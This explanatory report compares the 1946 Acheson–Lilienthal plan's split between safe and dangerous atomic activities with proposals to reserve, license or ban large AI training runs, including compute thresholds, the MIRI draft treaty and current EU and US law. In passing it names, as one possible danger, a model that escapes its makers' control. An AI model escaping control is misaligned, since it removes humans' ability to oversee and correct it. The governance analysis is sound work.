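# Dividing Lines Between Permitted and Internationally Reserved AI Activities

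## The 1946 division of atomic activities and the AI terms needed to compare it

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report is a plan for the international control of atomic energy that five consultants wrote for the US State Department in March 1946. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the activities that could be a step towards a bomb, and that nations and private firms carry on the rest. No government put the plan into effect, but some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) governance have returned to it because they face a similar difficulty. The chips and methods behind a medical assistant are largely the same as those behind a system that could help someone build a weapon, or that its makers could not control. States that wanted to reserve some AI work for an international body would have to specify which work and how to tell it from the rest.

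The comparison between AI and nuclear technology is common but disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Some of them treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and one (Emery-Xu et al., 2024) explicitly revives the 1946 idea of international control. Critics answer that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private firms do much of the AI work. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair reason to examine the 1946 division closely, including its mistakes.

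### Why the consultants rejected inspection

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, appointed a committee to study controls on atomic energy ahead of talks at the United Nations, chaired by his under secretary, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the detailed work to a five-member board led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They worked for about seven weeks, toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and finished on 16 March. They described their report as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build". According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*,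 the board followed Oppenheimer's lead in putting the proposed international authority at the centre of its plan.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the remedy that most people then had in mind, in which states would outlaw the bomb, continue developing atomic energy for peaceful ends, and admit international inspectors. Much of the work towards a power station is the same as the work towards a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to find out what the operators meant to do with a lawful product. For a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the common form, they cited an estimate of 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as meters and accounts. They doubted that able scientists would take such jobs, which offered "a motive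 pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind the science, and then to miss any factory that worked on a principle unknown to it.

Their main objection was political. A nation that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat as well, and a treaty that leaves uranium and reactors in national hands leaves that suspicion in place. They thought that even the most technically skilled inspectors could not overcome this problem.

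The Acheson–Lilienthal Report therefore proposed changing what would count as a violation. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the agreement, and other states need no evidence about where the ore is going. The report called such a mine a "red light". The consultants reasoned that a prohibited operation is easier to detect than the misuse of a permitted one. They still regarded inspection as vital, but they hoped to confine systematic inspection to raw materials and leave most of the rest to the Authority's own engineers, who would learn much by running plants and visiting the reactors they had licensed.

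The argument depends on the consultants' view that nobody could hide the whole effort of making a bomb, because getting from mine to weapon took so many large and distinctive operations. It is much less clear that an AI effort would be as hard to hide.

### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority and added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Historians at the Department of Energy treat the penalties as his one major change, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes others. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything significant. He also shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry, although the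 consultants had classed both as dangerous. On this account, Baruch had redrawn the line between reserved and permitted activities before the United States put any plan to the Commission.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with all atomic weapons destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. He also proposed keeping the veto. Neither side changed its position. At the end of December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council, and the plan failed there. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and quotes Gromyko's later remark that he was certain Stalin would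 not have given it up.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure, so it is poor evidence about the line itself. The two governments quarrelled over the veto and over who should disarm first, and a better division of activities would hardly have reconciled them. Because of the failure, nobody has operated a line of this kind, and any claim about how well it would have worked rests on the consultants' reasoning.

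### The test and the seven activities

The consultants called an activity safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, given a minimum of supervision and without any reliance on the good intentions of the operators. They called an activity dangerous if its installation, as built or after "subtle alterations", would solve one of the three main problems that face anyone who wants a bomb:

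1. getting the raw materials;
2. producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and of good enough quality;
3. turning that plutonium or uranium into weapons.

An activity counted as dangerous if it solved even one of the problems of making a bomb. Uranium mining therefore counted, even though a bomb-maker would also need plants and weapons workshops. The phrase about subtle alterations covered reactors that made no bomb material at the time but could do so if their operators ran them slightly differently.

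The consultants then softened the test for small quantities and for denatured material. Denaturing, as they understood it, meant adding a substance to uranium-235 or plutonium so that it would still work in a reactor but would not make an effective explosive unless the substance was removed. Plants whose material was both denatured and too little for a bomb could count as safe, provided they did not make large amounts of suitable material. Plants that met only one of the two conditions might also count as safe, under some supervision. Plants that used or made large amounts of undenatured material were dangerous.

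With this test they classified seven activities. They put three on the safe side:

1. the use of radioactive material as tracers in science, medicine and technology;
2. small research reactors that run on denatured fuel, at a power too low to make a militarily significant amount of new material;
3. large power reactors that run on denatured fuel, with supervision of their design, construction and operation.

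They put four on the dangerous side:

4. prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
5. enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235;
6. the operation of reactors that make plutonium, and of the plants that extract it;
7. research and development in atomic explosives.

The consultants acknowledged that the power reactors were the marginal case. They estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one such reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs, because it would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste and denaturant from the fuel, and build weapons plants. This is an early estimate of what is now called breakout time, the time a state would need to build what an agreement forbids after leaving or breaking it. The safe reactors also depended on the dangerous ones for fuel. For every kilowatt from a safe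 reactor, roughly one more would have to come from the Authority's own plants, so about half of atomic power would stay an international monopoly. The consultants accepted this but did not extend the monopoly to all atomic activities, because they thought a total monopoly would be too hard to live under.

The weak part of the plan was denaturing, which two of the three safe activities relied on. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it is not technically possible in the sense the consultants intended, although people believed at the time that it was. The consultants warned that new discoveries might undo denaturing and that the line "will not stay fixed", but the plan's economic appeal, a large private and national power industry, depended on their mistaken technical judgement. Anyone who proposes a similar line for AI should expect to make a similar mistake.

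### How developers make and run an AI model

Here, an AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly while the model processes huge amounts of text and other data, until its predictions are good. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

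Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because outsiders can obtain the whole model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means weights, and acknowledges that its overall performance trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, two models whose makers keep them private. Whether Kimi K3 counts as a frontier model depends on how close to the best models "near" is taken to mean.

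**Chips.** Training and running such models takes specialised processors that do vast numbers of simple calculations at once. Compute is the amount of calculation that chips do, or their capacity to do it. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. One can estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak FLOP/s of each chip, and the fraction of that peak the run achieves.

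The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a computing budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or some 3.1 billion chip-seconds, for a model from a South Korean government programme. A B200 has a peak rate of very roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training, so the budget allows at most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a real run would use less. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. By that estimate, the budget for A.X K2 was at most about a sixteenth of the computation used for Grok-3. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

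**Pre-training** is the first and most general stage of training, and it uses most of the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A.X K2 shows that several hundred chips can be enough for a smaller model. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but still needs to be adapted to any particular use.

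**Post-training** is all training of a model after pre-training. Fine-tuning is post-training that adapts a model to new tasks or behaviour, for instance by training it on X-ray images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, and they alternate this training with tests. Post-training has usually taken less compute and more human labour than pre-training. The Safety Report found that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more data.

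**Inference** is running a trained model to get outputs from it. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but uses more compute for each answer. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3, which a mid-sized firm could easily afford but a private person could not.

Who can fine-tune and run a model depends on who has its weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can query a model but never possess it. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026.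 Since then, anyone with enough hardware has been able to fine-tune and run it without asking the company.

Research continues throughout all these stages. Developers spend a lot testing training methods on many smaller runs before they commit to a large one. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases that finding on the finances of OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Counting only the FLOP used to train finished models therefore leaves out most of the computing that went into developing them.

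### A provisional pairing

The table lists the seven activities of 1946 beside the AI stages that resemble them most, with the main reason to doubt each match. A narrow model is built for a single task or field and cannot be used as a general problem solver.

| Atomic activity | Class in 1946 | Possible AI counterpart | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | Dangerous | None that is clear | AI has no scarce natural ingredient |
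| Enrichment | Dangerous | Chip fabrication | Chips serve every kind of computing |
| Plutonium production | Dangerous | Large pre-training runs | The product is a file that people can copy |
| Research on explosives | Dangerous | Research on training methods | The same research improves harmless products |
| Power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe if supervised | Running trained models with safeguards | Users may be able to remove the safeguards |
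| Small research reactors | Safe | Small training runs and fine-tuning | Fine-tuning starts from a finished model |
| Tracers | Safe | Narrow models | Some narrow fields are themselves hazardous |

The first row shows a real difference between atomic energy and AI. Barnard and colleagues were reassured that atomic energy needs uranium, and wrote that the problem would be vastly more difficult if it could come from clay, iron or some other common material. AI is closer to that harder case, because chips are made largely of silicon, which is everywhere, and much of the training data comes from the internet. Only the factories that turn common material into advanced chips are scarce, and this is the best reason to pair them with enrichment plants.

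Several of the works in Hatz's review suggest a different pairing, in which chips are the counterpart of fissile material. A large training run would then use the material, so it would correspond to making the weapon rather than making plutonium. The choice of pairing matters to anyone applying the 1946 test because it determines which of the three problems a training run solves.

People who disagree about the general comparison between atomic energy and AI often focus on different stages of production. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) objects that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while weaponised AI promises to be neither. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the usual reply that a trained model is intangible, but developing a frontier model takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. Both can be right, because factories and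 large computing centres are much like the plants of 1946, but the consultants dealt with nothing like a finished set of weights. This difference most weakens the comparison between denatured fuel and AI safeguards. The consultants thought that removing a denaturant would take a complex installation and considerable engineering skill, whereas safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, according to the Safety Report, and no developer can recall the weights after release.

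Research on training methods is also a weak match for research on explosives because its benefits are broader. Better training methods improve every kind of model, including those that nobody would want to restrict. The consultants expected few peaceful by-products from research on explosives, and wanted the Authority to do this research itself so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers.

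So each row of the table is a guess that still has to be checked. The consultants could state their test in one sentence because they knew what the finished weapon was and which three problems had to be solved to make it. People who work on AI have not agreed on what the equivalent of the finished weapon is. It might be a model that helps to make a pathogen, one that breaks into computer networks, or one that escapes its makers' control, and the problems to be solved could differ for each.

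## Reserving, licensing and prohibiting an activity, and four tests for a line

The consultants of 1946 sorted atomic activities into safe and dangerous, but their plan relied on finer legal distinctions. Some safe work needed a licence and some did not. The Atomic Development Authority was to do all the dangerous work, which nations were forbidden to do. Similar distinctions matter for AI because proposals often mentioned together would treat the most advanced work very differently.

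*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one international consortium develop the most advanced AI while everyone else stops. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty led by the United States and China under which nobody would develop superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Together with the atomic record, these two proposals provide an example of each legal status.

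| Status | Who may do it | Atomic example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Anyone, without asking | Using radioactive tracers | Small training runs in the MIRI draft |
| Licensed | States or firms, with approval and under supervision | Running small research reactors | Medium-sized training runs in the MIRI draft |
| Reserved | Only an international body | Enriching uranium, in the 1946 plan | The largest training runs under MAGIC |
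| Prohibited | Nobody, the international body included | Testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, for parties to the 1963 test ban | The largest training runs in the MIRI draft |

Under the 1946 proposal, licensing would have worked through ownership. A nation that wanted a research reactor would have submitted its design to the Authority, obtained a licence and leased the denatured fuel. The Authority would have kept title to the fuel, and its staff would have had a right of access to the site under the lease.

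The example of a prohibited activity comes from 1963 because the 1946 plan contains none. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report considered the view that the dangers of atomic energy so outweighed its benefits that governments should "bury the whole idea" and outlaw further research. It rejected this view because no army of inspectors could enforce such a ban, and because the benefits were real and would help attract able people to the control system. The report assigned even research on explosives to the Authority.

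The wording of AI proposals can obscure whether an activity would be reserved, licensed or prohibited. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the largest training runs be "prohibited by default", but their consortium could still carry them out, so the runs would be reserved. *Taking control* (2023) likewise combines an exclusive mandate for MAGIC with a global cap on compute. The MIRI draft bans very large runs, but its technical body could authorise a few for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and these would in effect be licensed.

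US state laws do not currently reserve or prohibit large training runs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but, unlike a licence, does not require them to get approval before training a model.

An international body can also carry out an activity without having the sole right to it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Atomic Development Authority as a possible inspiration for a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or buy advanced systems and give underserved countries access to them. This role would not require anyone else to stop. The Collaborative would supply technology, as the Authority would have, but it would lack the monopoly that made the 1946 plan a control system.

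### Whether to reserve or prohibit

Whether to reserve or prohibit an activity depends largely on what one thinks makes it dangerous. The consultants blamed rivalry between nations, and concluded that the same mines and plants would be far less dangerous if an organisation acting for all nations controlled them.

Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make very advanced AI share human values. If they are right, moving the work to an international laboratory would remove the pressure to race but not the main hazard. Someone who mostly fears war or domination by one state has a stronger reason to prefer reserving the activity over banning it. The two positions may converge, because Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting their ban.

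A ban makes it harder to learn about the banned activity. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would learn about progress partly by monitoring medium-sized runs, which could use only methods on an approved list. It would probably learn less about what the forbidden methods can do than the Authority would have learned about weapons from its own research.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits on national programmes, though it might reduce national sovereignty. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This lack of precedent counts against the MIRI draft, but a monopoly has no strong precedent either.

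### Four tests

The consultants' argument depends on four conditions, though they did not list criteria for a good line. Each condition can serve as a test for any proposal to reserve or prohibit an activity.

**Necessity.** An activity passes this test if every known route to the danger requires it. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report relied on uranium being the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium cannot do so alone, but it can yield explosive material if a fairly substantial amount of uranium is used to start the process, so the report's consultants wanted to control thorium as insurance against leaks of uranium. The necessity test is stricter than their test for danger, which an activity could meet even if there was another way to solve the same problem. If several routes lead to the danger, a line has to block all of them.

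**Visibility.** An activity passes if the act itself is the breach, so that nobody has to prove a motive, and if outsiders can observe the act and tell it from permitted ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report put the first condition this way: "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Lawyers can meet that condition by drafting. The MIRI draft, for example, treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. Drafting cannot guarantee the second condition. For suspicious sites that the Authority had no right to enter, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report suggested that it present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state concerned to grant access.

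**Separability.** An activity passes if most of the valuable uses of the technology stay on the permitted side. The consultants feared that a complete monopoly would lose the plan its support and encourage deceit. They drew on a panel of scientists who thought atomic energy would probably be more valuable as a research tool than as a source of power. Since most research would remain under national and private control, the plan could pass this test even though the Authority would keep about half of atomic power.

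**Durability.** An activity passes if the line will keep meeting the other three tests for what the consultants called "the next decade or two". They saw little hope for a scheme meant to settle matters for longer, and they wanted arrangements flexible enough to cope with change during that period.

### Moving the line

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report warned that the line would not stay fixed. It also said that the line could be useful without being sharp, and that only constant re-examination could give confidence that it was in the right place. No control agency, in the report's view, deserved confidence unless it was qualified to do that re-examination.

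They expected that adding a new material to a working system would be easier than setting the system up. It seemed harder to withdraw a "safe" activity from national hands after new discoveries had shown it to be dangerous. They offered no method for doing this, but believed the difficulty was manageable.

The consultants thought that people would not be able to maintain fusion, the combining of light nuclei that powers the sun, on earth for the foreseeable future. Six years later, in 1952, the United States tested a hydrogen device. A line based on control of uranium would still have been enough, because the device needed an ordinary atomic explosion to set it off, but the consultants had not relied on this fact about bomb design.

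Unlike the 1946 plan, the MIRI draft includes a procedure for changing its limits. The head of its technical body could change a compute threshold or the boundary of restricted research immediately if delay posed a security risk. To last beyond thirty days, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and either of these rivals could veto it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year, since they can become too strict or too loose.

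### Uranium enrichment and data centres

A rule that reserves uranium enrichment does fairly well on the four tests, with some qualifications:

- **Necessity:** The rule fails alone, because a bomb-maker can use plutonium, as the makers of the Nagasaki bomb did. It passes in combination with the rule that reserved plutonium production.
- **Visibility:** It passes. Any enrichment plant outside the Authority would have been a breach, whatever its owner intended, and the plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power.
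- **Separability:** It passes if the Authority supplies fuel to everyone else. The margin is smaller than the consultants believed, because denaturing would not have protected that fuel as they expected.
- **Durability:** It passes for roughly the period they had in mind. They warned in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that it was "not a law of nature" that separation plants had to be so bulky. Commercial plants using gas centrifuges, which need much less power and are easier to hide, began to appear in the 1970s.

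Suppose that only an international body could own or run a data centre, a building full of networked computers. The rule would probably pass the necessity test at present, because developing a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. It would partly pass the visibility test. Any other operator would be in breach whatever the computers were doing, and Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). They think finding sites may become quite difficult below about 100. The rule's durability is doubtful, since better methods could let smaller sites do the same work.

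The rule fails on separability because data centres also hold bank records, hospital systems and email, and run the AI models that firms already use. An international body with the sole right to operate them would have to run much of the world's ordinary computing. This is close to the complete monopoly that the consultants thought would be too hard to live under, and it would cover far more of the economy than atomic energy did in 1946.

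A narrower rule can avoid this failure, but it makes breaches harder to detect. The MIRI draft leaves large data centres in private hands but requires owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring. Owners could keep running existing models but could not train a new one above the training limit. A declared data centre would therefore not be evidence of a breach, and inspectors would have to find out what its chips were doing. That is easier than proving a motive, because training and running a model are different computations, but it requires close and continuing access.

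Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first, but hope that mechanisms built into the chips will later do much of the checking. They estimate that mechanisms able to resist a state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop. The consultants suggested making the iron or lead structure of power reactors non-removable, with no provision for inserting uranium or thorium, so that an operator could not easily make bomb material. Both proposals would build the limit into the equipment, so that inspectors have less to check.

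### The objection that AI has no uranium

Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that any AI activity could play the role that uranium mining and enrichment played in the 1946 plan. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) that AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries. By their count, firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. They also see no equivalent in AI of the division between civil and military nuclear programmes. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, whereas the same AI system might help one user to design a medicine and another to make a neurotoxin. Once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its spread.

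They would therefore put more effort into rules for behaviour. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited how navies manoeuvred near each other without restricting the ships themselves.

The number of firms is the weaker part of this objection. A line could still hold with hundreds of developers if they all needed the same scarce input, and for now large-scale compute is such an input. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute, and that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* develops the comparison with uranium in detail. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models, much as mines and mills produce the uranium concentrate that plants then enrich. The paper treats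 a chip as more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, and a data centre as like an enrichment plant. Compute may be easier to control than uranium in one respect, since some steps in making chips depend on a single company.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on very compute-intensive AI development would mostly be ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. This conclusion assumes chips with built-in verification mechanisms and does not extend to AI that needs little compute.

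Part of the objection still holds. Border officials can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but they cannot detect chips that way. States that obtained information about bomb design often still failed to build a bomb, whereas someone with moderate expertise can use published weights without paying for the training. A line based on compute therefore has to take effect before a model exists.

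Compute separates large projects from small ones, not peaceful uses from harmful ones, so it helps only if most of the valuable uses don't need the largest projects. Its usefulness may also fade, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for any given capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that controls on compute may mainly affect when a capability spreads and to whom, and that societies should use the delay to prepare defences.

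## Large training runs above a compute threshold

Researchers and governments most often propose drawing the line at a training-compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run would fall under a rule. Developers could carry on as before with runs below the threshold.

A compute threshold suits training because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. Barnett helped write the MIRI draft. "A few" is low for the largest models, since Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3, but training still takes at least a hundred times more. Governments therefore need to watch only a fairly small number of very large sites before a model exists, whereas afterwards they would have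 to watch every small site that might hold a copy.

States could not easily return to the position they were in before a dangerous model was trained. A model is a file, and the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Barnett argues that a state that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy survived. The consultants of 1946 had a similar reason for starting their controls at the uranium mine.

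Compute is also easy to count. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, notes that software crosses borders easily, while large amounts of computation are scarce and expensive, like enriched uranium, and can be audited. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that counting operations gives regulators an objective trigger early enough to intervene. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settle for compute as a proxy. Critics dispute how well compute tracks danger.

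According to Barnett, a threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and any model that developers can train below the threshold is harmless. The first condition depends mostly on chips, and the second depends on where the threshold is set.

### The arithmetic

The usual estimate is the product of chips, seconds, peak FLOP/s and utilisation, the fraction of the peak that a run achieves. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting existing models, gives a breakdown of this kind for EU purposes. In one small stage, 16 Nvidia B200 chips ran for 10,674 seconds, or about three hours, at 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s:

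16 × 10,674 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP

Chips have higher peak rates on shorter numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, one H100 does about 10^15 FLOP a second, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Sixteen of them reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters.

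| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Very large clusters may not sustain half utilisation, so the lower rows are probably a little fast.

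A second method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For the common type of language model, training takes about six operations for every weight and every token (a word or part of a word in the training data), two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust it. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those active weights count. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) lists about 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Six times their product is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues use. An inspector with access to a site could make both estimates and ask for an explanation if the chips had done far more work than the model required.

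An agreement also has to specify how to compare operations in different number formats. The MIRI draft counts the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If equivalence is proportional to the length of the numbers, 10^24 operations count as 10^24 on 8-bit numbers and 2 × 10^24 on 32-bit numbers. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would then speed up a run without lowering its counted total.

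### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

Before a training run in the middle band began, the state would give the technical body an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to all the code and training data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

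The draft describes its figures as best guesses. It gives three reasons for choosing 10^24: models near the state of the art in August 2025 had used slightly more, models below that level are not expected to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and some margin is needed because algorithms improve. The draft acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. It errs toward a lower limit on the view that one set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

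The reasons for a 10^22 threshold are more practical. A hobbyist would be unlikely to run 16 H100s for a week by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted limits below what they already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect because published weights, unlike ships, cannot be recalled and destroyed in front of foreign observers. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models and restricts only large modifications to them. A country without such a model could run the open ones but could not train its own equivalent.

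The training limits depend on the 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters. States would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues give three main reasons for choosing 16. Anyone who stayed under the limit would need two years to reach the prohibited amount of training compute. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Smaller clusters are harder to find, which was a reason not to set the limit lower, although Scher and colleagues say it might have to drop to eight.

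The two-year figure applies only to someone who obeys the chip limit while breaking the training limit. A state that cheats would probably break both. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it would be to find a site with 1,000 chips, let alone a smaller one. A hidden site with 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and one with 1,000 in 12 days. Intelligence agencies, chip sales records and whistleblowers would offer more protection against a determined state than the 16-chip rule.

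A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed the banned compute threshold in little more than a day, so monitoring there would have to be nearly continuous. An annual audit would find the breach long after the model had been trained.

### Thresholds in current law

Governments already use training-compute thresholds, though for a much milder purpose than international reservation. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also classify a model this way on other grounds. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks involving cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights.

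Enforcement of these rules began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the authorities can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not require permission to start a large run, and a provider that meets its duties may train a model of any size. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The MIRI draft has no such exclusion because it applies to the computation itself.

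California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A California Assembly committee added the revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025, initially at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A revenue test makes sense in a law about disclosure, but an agreement meant to stop anyone from making a dangerous model could not exempt developers for being small.

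Neither the EU Act nor the state laws prohibit large training runs or reserve them for an international body. These laws also attach no duty to the compute a developer uses to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same omission in every threshold regime it compares.

The exact number of models above each line is uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimates many of the figures from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute it knew. Its list from about mid-2025 has 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out that another 22 also reach that level. Several of the 33, such as Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25, are so close to the line that their true compute could easily be below it.

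| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Known or estimated models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | MIRI draft, for further training of older models | At least 324 in May 2025 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft, as a ban | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 33 in mid-2025, and 22 uncertain |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 2 in mid-2025, one of them a speculative estimate |

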